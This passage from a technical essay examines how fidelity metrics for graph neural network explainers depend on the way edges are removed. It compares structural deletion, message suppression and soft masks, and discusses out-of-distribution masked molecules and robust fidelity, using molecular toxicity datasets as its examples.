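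Soft masks are the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear what the complement of a soft mask should be. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines the complement of a hard mask by flipping every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, and converts soft masks to hard ones with a threshold. Without a threshold, the complement usually uses one minus each weight. A bond with weight 0.4 in the explanation then has weight 0.6 in the complement, so it is present in both graphs. If an explainer gave every bond a weight of 0.5, the two graphs would be identical, and Fidelity+ would equal Fidelity− regardless of what the model had learned.

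### What PyTorch Geometric does by default

Many evaluators inherit this choice from their software without noticing. The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* passes the full edge list to the model twice, once with the explainer's mask and once with one minus the mask, so it never deletes an edge. In *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, the layer computes its messages as usual, then multiplies each one by its edge's mask value. This is message suppression if the mask is hard and message scaling if it is soft, and the fidelity function doesn't apply a threshold of its own.

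Two details of the code affect the scores. The library sets the same mask on every message-passing layer, as Debian's copy of *utils.py* shows, so an evaluator can't use this method to suppress a bond in only one layer. When a layer adds self-loops, which let an atom pass its own vector to itself, their mask value is always 1.

If the explanation also scores atoms, the library multiplies their features by the node mask, as in Debian's *explainer.py*. This combines the kind of removal SubgraphX uses with message suppression.

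The same library can also cut the graph. Debian's *explanation.py* has one method that returns the explanation subgraph and another that returns its complement, and the evaluator can run the model on both. But the first method keeps everything with a score above zero. If an explainer gives every bond a small positive score, the method returns the whole molecule, so the evaluator needs to apply a cut-off beforehand.

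### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression always agree for some kinds of layer, and show with examples that they can differ for others. In their smallest example, a node $v$ has incoming edges from $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the layer weights each message by one over the number of neighbours. The evaluator removes the edges from $a$ and $b$.

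| | Weight on the message from $c$ | What $v$ receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1/3 | $(\psi_a + \psi_b + \psi_c)/3$ |
| Structural deletion | 1 | $\psi_c$ |
| Message suppression | 1/3 | $\psi_c/3$ |

Suppose that node $v$ averages the messages from three neighbours, and each message is the number 3. Deleting two of the edges leaves the average at 3, because the remaining message is also 3. Suppressing those two messages instead sets them to zero but still counts them in the average, which falls to 1. An evaluator who deletes the edges would conclude that they don't matter, and one who suppresses the messages would conclude that they account for two-thirds of the input. Both are correct about the operation they used.

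The two kinds of removal give the same output whenever each layer meets two conditions:

- The aggregator *absorbs zero*, meaning that adding a zero message never changes the result. A sum does this. A mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- The coefficients are *edge-set free*, meaning that the weight on a surviving edge doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start with the same atom vectors, so they produce the same messages. The removed messages add nothing in either run, and the surviving ones have the same weights. The atoms therefore have the same vectors at the next layer. The final readout must also depend only on those vectors, which is why the result assumes that no atoms disappear.

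GIN meets both conditions because it adds its messages with a weight of 1. GCN fails the second because its weights depend on node degree, and GATv2 fails it because its softmax rescales attention over the remaining neighbours. If an atom's three neighbours have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the evaluator deletes the edges from the first two, the last neighbour's weight rises to 1. Under suppression it stays at 0.2. Mean aggregation fails the first condition even if its coefficients are constant.

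The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that takes the mean of messages weighted by the number of neighbours fails both conditions, but the weighting cancels the division in the mean and leaves a plain sum.

For layers that add their messages, Di Mauro and colleagues also give the exact gap between the two interventions at the first layer. With $E$ the set of edges and $U$ the removed ones, it is

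$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

The sum runs only over the remaining edges, so the disagreement comes entirely from edges that the evaluator meant to leave unchanged. In the small case, the sum is $(1 - 1/3)\,\psi_c$, which is 2 when the message is 3. Larger shifts in the weights don't always produce a larger disagreement. If two weights each rise by 2 on messages of 1 and −1, the changes cancel and the disagreement is 0, while a single weight rising by 1 on a message of 1 gives a disagreement of 1.

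Nitrobenzene shows how this affects Fidelity−. Suppose the model is a GCN and we keep only the two N–O bonds. The weight on an oxygen's message to the nitrogen is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$ under suppression and $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} \approx 0.41$ under deletion. The carbons change much more. For a ring carbon with two bonds, the weight on its own vector stays at 1/3 under suppression but rises to 1 under deletion, at every layer. The readout therefore receives six carbons with scaled-down vectors under suppression, six isolated carbons with full-strength vectors under deletion, and no carbons if the evaluator also drops isolated atoms. All three versions count as "keeping only the explanation", and the nitro group differs between them only by a small change in its weights.

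Di Mauro and colleagues checked that a violation can change a model's output. They built small untrained models, tried every possible set of removed edges on one irregular graph, and recorded the largest difference in the output logit between deletion and suppression.

| Layer | Absorbs zero | Edge-set free | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN (sum, weights of 1) | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
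| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two models of GraphSAGE, another standard architecture, share the same random weights and differ only in the aggregator, so the 0.410 gap is due to the mean aggregator. The sizes of the other gaps mean little, because a test with random weights on one graph doesn't show how much the two interventions differ in a trained model.

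### Scoring each ranking both ways

An explainer also has to remove or weaken edges while computing its scores, and its intervention may not match the evaluator's. Di Mauro and colleagues tested all four combinations of explainer and evaluator interventions.

They used Integrated Gradients (IG), a general attribution method. Each directed edge gets a gate, a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The method gradually opens all the gates together, measures at each step how sensitive the target logit is to each gate, and adds up these sensitivities for each edge. The scores sum to the difference between the target logit with all gates open and with all gates closed. One version applies the gate before the layer computes degrees or attention, which imitates structural deletion, and the other multiplies the finished message by the gate, which imitates suppression. Each version produces its own ranking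 of edges.

To score a ranking, the team removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the directed edges, recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell, and took the area under that curve. They scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. The nine datasets were BA-2Motifs, three other synthetic tasks, Reddit-Binary and four molecular collections (MUTAG, Mutagenicity, BACE and Tox21, a set of toxicity assays). They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. They left Tox21 out of the main comparison because its classifiers did little better than always predicting the majority class.

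The GIN models served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference between deletion and suppression for them. Across nine datasets, the largest gap on the target logit was 0.000009, which is rounding error.

That left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations. The table shows how far the matching ranking led the mismatched one in area. The matching ranking is the one built with structural gates under "scored by deletion" and the one built with message gates under "scored by suppression". A negative number means the mismatched ranking had the larger area. The last two columns repeat the test with GNNExplainer.

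| Dataset and model | IG, scored by deletion | IG, scored by suppression | GNNExplainer, scored by deletion | GNNExplainer, scored by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
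| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

For IG, each ranking won under its own kind of removal in 9 of the 11 combinations, sometimes by a large margin. On Mutagenicity, a lead of 0.892 in area is an average difference of about 1.8 in the logit, since the curve runs only from 0 to 50%.

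The team's main statistic is the sum of the two leads, which they call the interaction. It measures whether the comparison between rankings depends on how the evaluator removes edges, and it was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. The interaction can be positive even when one ranking wins under both kinds of removal. This happens with the message-built ranking on Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted houses and the interaction is 1.131. The exception is BA-2Motifs, where the interaction averaged −0.263, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but was positive in two-layer models and negative in deeper ones.

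The IG result is not very surprising. A ranking built by closing message gates should do well when the evaluator silences messages, much as SubgraphX does well on a metric close to the one it optimises. The effect matters for evaluation because it is big enough to change which explainer scores best. If two explainers use different interventions internally, the evaluator's choice of removal can favour one of them regardless of how good their explanations are.

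The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. Each mask beat the other under its own kind of removal in only 4 of 11 combinations, all molecular. Under deletion, the structurally built mask clearly led in nine. Under suppression, the message-built mask clearly led in five and clearly trailed in five. This is probably partly because GNNExplainer tunes its mask to preserve the prediction, whereas the test measures how much the prediction falls after removal. Noise is probably another reason. Different random starts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and a separate pilot found no sign that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation.

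In a simpler check that avoids comparing two noisy masks, the team took one ranking from PyTorch Geometric's standard GNNExplainer and scored it under both suppression and deletion. The two scores differed clearly in 7 of 11 combinations, five times in favour of suppression and twice in favour of deletion, so adding a constant can't correct for the choice.

The preprint also compares GNNExplainer with SubgraphX under structural deletion, with both marking the same number of directed edges. GNNExplainer's explanations flipped the model's prediction more often in seven of the nine completed combinations, whereas SubgraphX led by a wide margin in the survey's BBBP benchmark. The two comparisons use different models, datasets and scores, so we can't attribute the reversal to the kind of removal, but SubgraphX's lead clearly depends on the set-up.

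### Logits, probabilities and half bonds

Di Mauro and colleagues measure three outputs from the same runs: the logit of the predicted class, its margin over the other classes, and its probability. With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits, and the probability depends only on the margin. If removal lowers the logits from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, the predicted class's logit falls by 1, but the margin stays at 2 and the probability at 0.88. Probabilities also flatten out near 1, so a substantial fall in margin from 6 to 4 only lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982.

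These differences changed some of the results. The interaction was positive in 10 combinations on the logit. SPMotif lost its positive interaction on the margin and the probability, and BA-2Motifs gained one on the probability, which left 9 positive combinations on the margin and 10 on the probability. For the fixed GNNExplainer ranking on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the larger area on the logit (by 0.363) and deletion gave the larger area on the probability (by 0.029).

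It also matters whether an evaluator removes directed edges or whole bonds. Nitrobenzene has 9 bonds but 18 directed edges. An evaluator who removes half of the directed edges might cut all 9 bonds in one direction, or cut 4 bonds completely and a fifth in one direction. An N–O bond cut in one direction might still carry the oxygen's message to the nitrogen but not the nitrogen's message to the oxygen. No training molecule contains such a bond, so removing directed edges adds another kind of unfamiliar input, unrelated to chemistry. When the team added the scores of each bond's two directed edges and removed whole bonds, each IG ranking won under its own removal in all 11 combinations, up from 9, and the interaction on BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332.

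These numbers should be generalised with caution. All the tasks classify whole graphs, and the three GATv2 combinations are all molecular, so we can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the domain. The experiment removes at most half of the edges and doesn't measure Fidelity−, for which an evaluator may remove 80% of the molecule. After discarding an earlier run, the researchers also added datasets and chose the logit as the main output, and they acknowledge that the plan is therefore not a clean preregistration. None of this weakens the GIN result, which follows from a proof.

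### Why hard and soft rankings disagree

Three years earlier, Amara and colleagues had compared fidelity rankings under hard removal, which deletes edges and any nodes left unconnected, and soft removal, which sets edge weights to zero. They kept the ten highest-scoring bonds from each explainer, measured how well those bonds preserved the model's output, and ranked the explainers on six datasets. The top three differed between hard and soft removal on every dataset except Benzene. Under soft removal, Grad-CAM and Occlusion (which removes parts of the input one at a time and records the effect) ranked highest on four datasets. Under hard removal, the rankings showed no clear pattern across datasets.

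Amara and colleagues suggest that hard removal penalises explainers that mark scattered bonds, because the model can't pass messages between disconnected pieces. That seems right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing messages also disconnects the pieces. For a GIN, suppressing an edge's messages gives the same output as deleting the edge. Their models included GINs, so if hard removal meant deletion and soft removal meant suppression, the two should have produced identical rankings for those GINs.

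The two studies are consistent because Amara and colleagues' soft removal does not suppress messages. A zero weight in their GINE layer still lets the neighbour's vector through, and their hard removal drops atoms that the proof requires the evaluator to keep. Their fine-tuning experiment also fits this account. They fine-tuned a model on MUTAG graphs after removing 90% of the edges, starting with the annotated toxic groups, and its accuracy fell by 28% with hard removal but by only 10% with soft removal. They conclude that a model can still learn from edges with zero weight. When a paper reports "soft" fidelity, readers therefore need to know where the model applies the zero weight to tell what the evaluator removed.

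### Choosing a removal and reporting it

Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend one intervention over the other, and I don't think the evidence would support a recommendation. Structural deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules. Message suppression keeps the molecule intact but puts the model's internal computation in a state that never arose in training. In a GATv2, the attention weights at an atom normally add up to 1, but after suppression the remaining weights may add up to only 0.2. With either method, a large change in output shows that the model is sensitive to the intervention, but doesn't show that the explainer found the real cause of toxicity.

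How to remove an edge should depend on the question. Deleting the bond tests what the model would predict if two atoms were not bonded, while suppressing the message tests whether the model relied on information passed along the bond. For questions about an atom's identity, such as whether it matters that an atom is nitrogen, blanking its features is a closer match than changing its bonds. A chemist who wants to know what happens when a nitro group is replaced would do better to substitute a realistic structure, because real compounds don't have gaps where a group was removed. Setting edge weights to zero is a poor choice unless the evaluator has checked the layer's formula. Unthresholded soft masks are also a poor choice, at least for claims about removal.

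A GIN can also help test the code. If its layers only sum messages and every atom stays in the graph, deleting an edge and suppressing it should give the same output up to rounding error. If they don't, the code has a bug or applies the zero in a different place than the evaluator thinks.

Di Mauro and colleagues ask authors to report the intervention, the model output they use, the target class and the unit of removal. Authors should also say what happens to atoms that lose all their bonds and whether the masks are hard. One sentence can cover all of this, such as "We compute Fidelity+ on the probability of the predicted class, removing whole bonds by structural deletion, keeping isolated atoms, and using hard masks at sparsity 0.8."

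If the question doesn't determine which kind of removal to use, the evaluator can score the same explanations under both. This takes one extra run of the model for each graph with edges removed, and no retraining. If the same explainer scores best both times, the choice didn't matter for that comparison. Otherwise, the paper should report both results, because the winner depends on the kind of removal.

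## Testing whether masked molecules have distorted the score

The fidelity formulas return a number for any molecule, however badly masking has damaged it. A bad score may mean that the explainer marked the wrong bonds, or that the model was not trained on anything like the remaining graph. To tell which, we need to know how masked molecules differ from real ones and whether the differences affect the model's output.

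### How a masked molecule leaves the training distribution

Nitrobenzene shows most of the changes. The table ignores hydrogens and, except in the third row, keeps atoms that have lost all their bonds.

| Graph given to the model | Atoms | Bonds | Bonds per atom | Rings | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole molecule | 9 | 9 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| only the two N–O bonds kept | 9 | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 7 |
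| the same, with isolated atoms dropped | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| both N–O bonds removed | 9 | 7 | 1.56 | 1 | 3 |
| two neighbouring ring bonds removed | 9 | 7 | 1.56 | 0 | 2 |

Size usually changes the most. Molecules in the MUTAG collection that Amara and colleagues use have 30 atoms on average. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that the nitro group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only 2 edges. So even for a perfect explanation, Fidelity− depends on the model's output for a graph about a tenth of the usual size. Node degrees also change, because an average MUTAG atom has about two bonds and both versions of the lone nitro group average well below that.

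Fidelity+ removes much less, but it can still break the rules of chemistry. Cutting one bond opens a benzene ring and leaves the carbons on either side with unfilled valences. The input features can then contradict the graph. In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025) use atom features that include the element, the number of hydrogens, the number of neighbours, and whether the atom is aromatic or in a six-membered ring. After an evaluator deletes a ring bond, those features still describe six aromatic carbons in a ring that no longer exists.

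A masked graph can also mislead when it is familiar to the model. Suppose the model's input lists only the elements and bonds of non-hydrogen atoms, and the evaluator removes both N–O bonds of nitrobenzene and drops the isolated oxygens. This leaves a benzene ring with one nitrogen attached, which is also how the input represents aniline, an amine. The MUTAG annotation counts amine groups as a cause of mutagenicity, so a model that has learned this may keep predicting "mutagenic", and the correct explanation gets a Fidelity+ near zero. With the richer features above, the nitrogen would still be listed with three neighbours and no hydrogens, so the graph would match no amine.

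Removing atoms can also split a molecule into disconnected pieces. This happened when Janisiów and colleagues removed the 10% of atoms that GNNExplainer ranked highest in a compound that blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart. They discarded the result as invalid, but a fidelity function does not check validity and would have scored it.

An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, note that adding or deleting even one edge can violate the usual node degrees, graph sizes or chemical constraints. They trained a second model to reconstruct graphs from the dataset and used its reconstruction errors to estimate how unusual an edited graph is. This estimate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits.

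The training set determines which edits are unusual, and with synthetic data the designer can choose the training set. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets in which the positive graphs contain triangles or pentagons, and made each negative graph by deleting one random edge from every such motif. Because the training graphs include many broken pentagons, cutting one edge of a pentagon gives the model a familiar kind of input, but deleting everything except the pentagon still gives it an unfamiliar one.

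### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Zheng and colleagues explain that a classifier with a low error rate must, on average, output probabilities close to the true ones, but only over graphs typical of the data. The explanation subgraph may never occur as a complete graph, so a low error rate doesn't show whether the classifier's output on it is accurate. Fidelity subtracts this output from the output on the original graph, which we can trust, so any error on the subgraph affects the score.

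We can write the mixture out. Let $p(G)$ be the true probability that molecule $G$ is mutagenic, and let $p(S)$ be the probability for a molecule when all we know is that it contains $S$. Then

$$f(G) - f(S) = \underbrace{p(G) - p(S)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{f(G) - p(G)}_{\text{error on the molecule}} - \underbrace{\big(f(S) - p(S)\big)}_{\text{error on the fragment}}$$

In the invented nitrobenzene example, the model gave 0.90 for the whole molecule and 0.30 for the two N–O bonds alone, for a Fidelity− of 0.60. Suppose the true probability that nitrobenzene is mutagenic is 0.92, and that 85% of molecules with a nitro group are mutagenic. The lost information is then 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, the model's error on the molecule is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02, and its error on the fragment is 0.30 − 0.85 = −0.55. Fidelity− is the lost information plus the error on the molecule minus the error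 on the fragment, or 0.07 − 0.02 + 0.55 = 0.60. Nearly all of the score comes from the model's error on the fragment, and only 0.07 from information that the explanation left out.

The same split works for Fidelity+, with the complement in place of $S$, though the error there is probably smaller.

An evaluator who knew $p(S)$ could calculate the error directly. For a common group such as nitro, the evaluator can estimate $p(S)$ as the share of molecules containing the group in the dataset that are mutagenic. But explainers often return odd combinations of bonds that occur in only a handful of molecules, too few for a reliable estimate, so evaluators usually have to look for indirect signs of distortion.

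### Comparing the graphs and their embeddings

One check needs no model at all. The evaluator computes some statistics for every original graph and every masked graph and measures how far apart the two sets are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are statistics of two original graphs, $y$ and $y'$ are statistics of two masked graphs, and $k$ is a function that returns a high value for similar inputs. If the masked graphs resemble the originals as much as the graphs within each set resemble each other, the MMD is 0.

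*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applies MMD to node degrees, clustering coefficients and the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that encodes its connections). Even the ground-truth explanations were usually far from the original graphs, so a perfect explainer would have the same problem. *D4Explainer* (2023) runs the same test on the edited molecules that explainers produce as counterfactuals from three molecular datasets.

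These statistics can miss distortions in molecules. The clustering coefficient depends on triangles, and a benzene ring has none, so breaking the ring leaves the coefficient at 0. It's also hard to say how large an MMD is too large, but the MMD between two random halves of the original test set is a sensible reference point.

A graph can look unusual by these statistics and still get a sensible output, so evaluators also compare embeddings, the vectors the model computes for whole graphs after the readout. Amara and colleagues did this for a GIN trained on MUTAG, using two different methods to project the embeddings of toxic molecules, non-toxic molecules and explanations of toxic molecules into two dimensions. In both projections, the explanations lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones.

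Amara and colleagues present this as an illustration of the OOD problem, arguing that the fragments are valid toxic fragments and that the model misjudges them because it lacks knowledge of such graphs. The picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier computes its prediction from these embeddings. Explanations that lie among the non-toxic molecules are simply those the model classifies as non-toxic. We would get the same picture if the model really needed more than a nitro group to predict "mutagenic". Both projection methods also distort distances, so it is better to measure distance in the original embedding space.

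In the newest measurement on molecules, Janisiów and colleagues masked parts of molecules by setting atom features to zero, then compared the embeddings with those of an ordinary test set for a solubility model. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Zeroed molecules lay further from the test set than molecules in which a generated fragment replaced the masked part, and many fell outside the training distribution. The masked molecules came from PubChem, a large public database, while the test set came from the solubility data, so some of the distance might have existed before masking. The same compounds unmasked would make a good baseline.

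The same team also tested whether zeroing hides the masked part of a molecule from the model. For each of several hundred substructures, they chose the two compounds containing it whose predicted solubilities differed the most, and masked everything the two don't share. If masking works, the two predictions should then be identical. Across all pairs, masking reduced the average difference from 2.91 to 1.80.

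Zeroed atoms still pass messages and count towards the average in the readout, so the size and shape of the masked part can leak into the prediction. But for some pairs the difference grew after masking, which leakage alone can hardly explain. Masking by zeroing may therefore introduce two errors at once, because the model can still use part of the removed information and the rest of the input is unlike anything in its training.

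### Scoring control explainers

Another approach is to score explanations whose quality we already know. Amara and colleagues used three controls. Truth marks the dataset's ground-truth explanation, Random gives every edge a random score, and Inverse marks exactly the edges that Truth leaves out. A good metric should rank Truth near the top and Inverse at the bottom.

They scored the controls by faithfulness, which is one minus the average absolute change in the probability of the true label when the model receives only the explanation. It measures the same thing as Fidelity−, but 1 is now the best score. The results were poor:

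- Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known ground truth except Benzene.
- Inverse came first by a wide margin on MNISTbin, a set of handwritten zeros and ones that researchers converted from images into graphs.
- Random came first on BA-2Motifs.

The score of 0.5 for Truth is suspiciously low. BA-HouseGrid is a balanced synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids, and the GIN classified every test graph correctly. If the model assigned the same class to every isolated motif, the probability would change by about 1 for half of the graphs and by about 0 for the other half, giving a score of 0.5. Outputting 0.5 for every motif would give the same score. So we'd expect a score of about 0.5 if the model got no information about the class from the isolated motifs, even though the motifs determine the label.

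The wins for Inverse and Random are less convincing because the explanations had different sizes. Amara and colleagues cut each real explainer's output to its top ten edges but scored the controls on their full masks. In MNISTbin, the true explanation covers on average 23.5% of the edges, so Inverse kept the other 76.5%. A model will often give much the same output for three-quarters of a graph as for the whole graph, whichever three-quarters it is. The imbalance is greater on MUTAG, where the true explanation covers 3.9% of the edges and Inverse covers 96.1%. Random gives practically every edge a nonzero score, so its full mask may have kept nearly the whole structure of the graph.

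The result for Truth is therefore stronger evidence about the OOD problem than the other two. Size still affects it, but here that effect is part of the problem, because the true explanation is that small.

Anyone repeating the test can remove the imbalance by giving all three controls the same number of edges. If the true explanation has 6 edges, Random should mark 6 edges chosen from the whole graph and Inverse 6 from outside the explanation. If Truth doesn't clearly beat both, the metric can't identify a correct explanation of that size, and there is little reason to trust its ranking of real explainers.

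In the exception, Benzene, the ground-truth explanation did not score low, even though a lone ring is far smaller than the molecules in the dataset. An unfamiliar input can produce a wrong output but doesn't always, so evaluators have to test each model and dataset rather than assume that masking has distorted the score.

### Removing edges that should not matter

On real molecules, Truth may score low because the model doesn't use what the chemists annotated. A third test avoids most of this problem by removing edges that can't affect the correct answer. If the model's accuracy still falls, lost information can't be the reason.

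BA-HouseGrid suits this test well. Each graph has a random Barabási–Albert base of 80 nodes, with two to five motifs attached. The base contains no information about the label, and the motifs make up only 6.5% of the edges on average, so an evaluator can typically delete 90% of the edges without touching a motif. Amara and colleagues removed edges in the order given by Inverse, which takes the uninformative ones first. The accuracy of the GIN fell, although the motifs that determine the label were still there. (It stopped falling once they fine-tuned the model on the reduced graphs.)

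Removing the edges outside the annotated nitro and amine groups also lowered accuracy on MUTAG, whether the edges were deleted or their weights were set to zero. This is weaker evidence of distortion, since the model may use the carbon rings that the annotation leaves out. For molecules, the Benzene dataset would be a better test. Its label depends only on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, so deleting a bond outside the rings can't change the correct label.

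The test needs only a trained model and a dataset with a known rule, and it also gives a rough estimate of the distortion. Suppose deleting 20 irrelevant bonds lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.3 on average. A Fidelity− of 0.35 for an explanation that leaves out 20 bonds is then mostly distortion, and a difference of 0.02 between two explainers is probably meaningless. The estimate applies only to the tested model, and extending it to a dataset without a known rule is a guess.

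### Artefact or real behaviour

A model's odd output on a fragment may be an artefact of the test, or it may be a fact about the model that an explanation should account for.

Most papers that discuss the problem treat it as an artefact. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) calls the masked molecule an "artificial reference point", and *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) says that modified graphs introduce "artificial evidence". The case for this view is strong, because a chemist wants to know why the model classified a whole molecule as toxic and will never need a prediction for two N–O bonds alone. Five copies of a GNN trained from different random starts could give the same output for every real molecule, but outputs ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 for a lone nitro group. The same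 explanation would then get five very different Fidelity− scores, although the chemist would see no difference between the models.

The opposing view is that faithfulness concerns only what the model uses. The same parameters produce the model's outputs on fragments and on whole molecules. If a GNN outputs 0.30 for a lone nitro group, then the nitro group is not sufficient for that GNN, and an explanation that names only the nitro group is incomplete. The missing part may be uninteresting, such as a minimum number of atoms, but the model depends on it. Di Mauro and colleagues come closest to this position when they describe deletion and message suppression as ways to answer different questions about a fixed computation.

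Another reason to use inputs from outside the training distribution is that two models can behave identically on familiar ones. Rules A and B in the first section, one requiring a nitro group and the other a nitro group and a ring, agree on every molecule in the training distribution. They differ only on inputs that have a nitro group but no ring. An evaluator who uses only inputs from the training distribution gives up the chance to find out which rule the model learned.

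It can be hard to tell whether masking has distorted the score for a particular molecule, as an example from Fang and colleagues shows. A molecule is mutagenic because of an amino group, but an explainer marks a carbon–chlorine bond instead. When the GNN receives only that bond, it still predicts "mutagenic", so the wrong explanation looks sufficient. Fang and colleagues attribute this prediction to an error caused by the unfamiliar input. But they also report that molecules with this chlorine group in the Mutagenicity dataset always carry an amino group. If so, a GNN could reach high accuracy by treating chlorine as a sign of mutagenicity. The prediction on the lone bond would then come from a learned shortcut, and the explainer would have been right about the model.

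We can partly test this by giving the model other small fragments, such as a carbon–carbon or a carbon–oxygen bond. If it predicts "mutagenic" for all of them, the prediction does not depend on chlorine. If it does so only for the fragment with chlorine, it is much more likely that the model is using the shortcut.

This also exposes a weakness in the real-behaviour view. Suppose a GNN gives every two-bond fragment about 0.5. Then no two-bond explanation is sufficient for this model, but that is equally true of good and bad explanations, so Fidelity− can't use it to rank explainers. The artefact view has a weakness too. To call 0.30 an error, we need a correct value to compare it with, and a lone nitro group has no toxicity label. The 0.85 in the earlier calculation is the share of mutagens among whole molecules that contain a nitro group, whereas the evaluator gave the model only the nitro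 group.

Much of the disagreement comes from these two questions, which Zheng and colleagues define separately. A classification task is explainable if a small subgraph contains nearly all the information that the molecule has about its true label. A classifier is explainable if a small subgraph contains nearly all the information about the classifier's own output. Neither implies the other. For example, a classifier that outputs "safe" for every input is explainable, because even an empty subgraph accounts for its output, but the task may not be. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide when the classifier is accurate enough and the explanations meet certain conditions.

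If we ask about the information in the molecule, the nitrobenzene model's output of 0.30 is an error, and a fair Fidelity− would be closer to 0.07 than to 0.60. The chlorine atom would do well by this standard if it always occurs together with an amino group, because knowing that a molecule contains it would then be enough to predict that the molecule is mutagenic. But removing the chlorine would not make the compound safe, because the chlorine predicts mutagenicity without causing it. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that an explanation can have high fidelity to a model without reflecting how the data came about.

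For this fixed model, 0.30 is the correct output, and 0.60 correctly measures how much the prediction depends on the other seven bonds. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on something besides the nitro group should take the 0.60 seriously and find out which of those bonds matter. But auditors often want to know only how the model behaves on molecules that someone might actually submit. That question is also about the fixed model, and the model's output on two isolated bonds is poor evidence for the answer.

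## Removing only a few edges at a time: robust fidelity

Fang and colleagues found that, by their estimate, a graph becomes more unusual as the number of edits grows, so one remedy is to delete fewer edges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed deleting a small random share of the edges in question, measuring the change in the prediction, and averaging over many random draws. They called the score robust fidelity and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model that can't be retrained.

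### What a perfect score would measure

Zheng and colleagues write their requirement that an explanation be small and nearly complete as two conditions:

$$I\big(\hat Y;\, G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}\big) \le \zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \le s$$

Here $\Psi(G)$ is the explanation subgraph the explainer returns for graph $G$, $\hat Y$ is the class the model outputs, and the user sets the limits $\zeta$ and $s$. $I$ is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. The bar means that we already know the graph contains $\Psi(G)$, so the first condition limits how much more we could learn about the prediction from the rest of the graph.

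Suppose a model gives every molecule a definite label and labels 85% of molecules with a nitro group "mutagenic". If we know only that a molecule has a nitro group, our uncertainty about the prediction is 0.61 bits, and seeing the rest of the molecule would remove it. If the explainer instead marks two ring bonds, and the model labels half of the molecules with such bonds mutagenic, our uncertainty is 1 bit. The nitro group is the better explanation because knowing it leaves us less uncertain about the prediction.

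Evaluators can't compute this quantity for real molecules because there are far too many possible graphs to estimate the probabilities. They need a substitute, and Zheng and colleagues call a substitute *well-behaved* if it always ranks explainers in the same order as the ideal:

$$I(\hat Y; G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi_1(G)}) \le I(\hat Y; G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi_2(G)}) \iff \text{Fid}(f,\Psi_2) \le \text{Fid}(f,\Psi_1)$$

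They also want a substitute that evaluators can estimate accurately from a reasonable number of graphs. But the ranking condition doesn't account for the size of the explanation. An explainer that marks the whole graph ranks first because it leaves no information outside its explanation.

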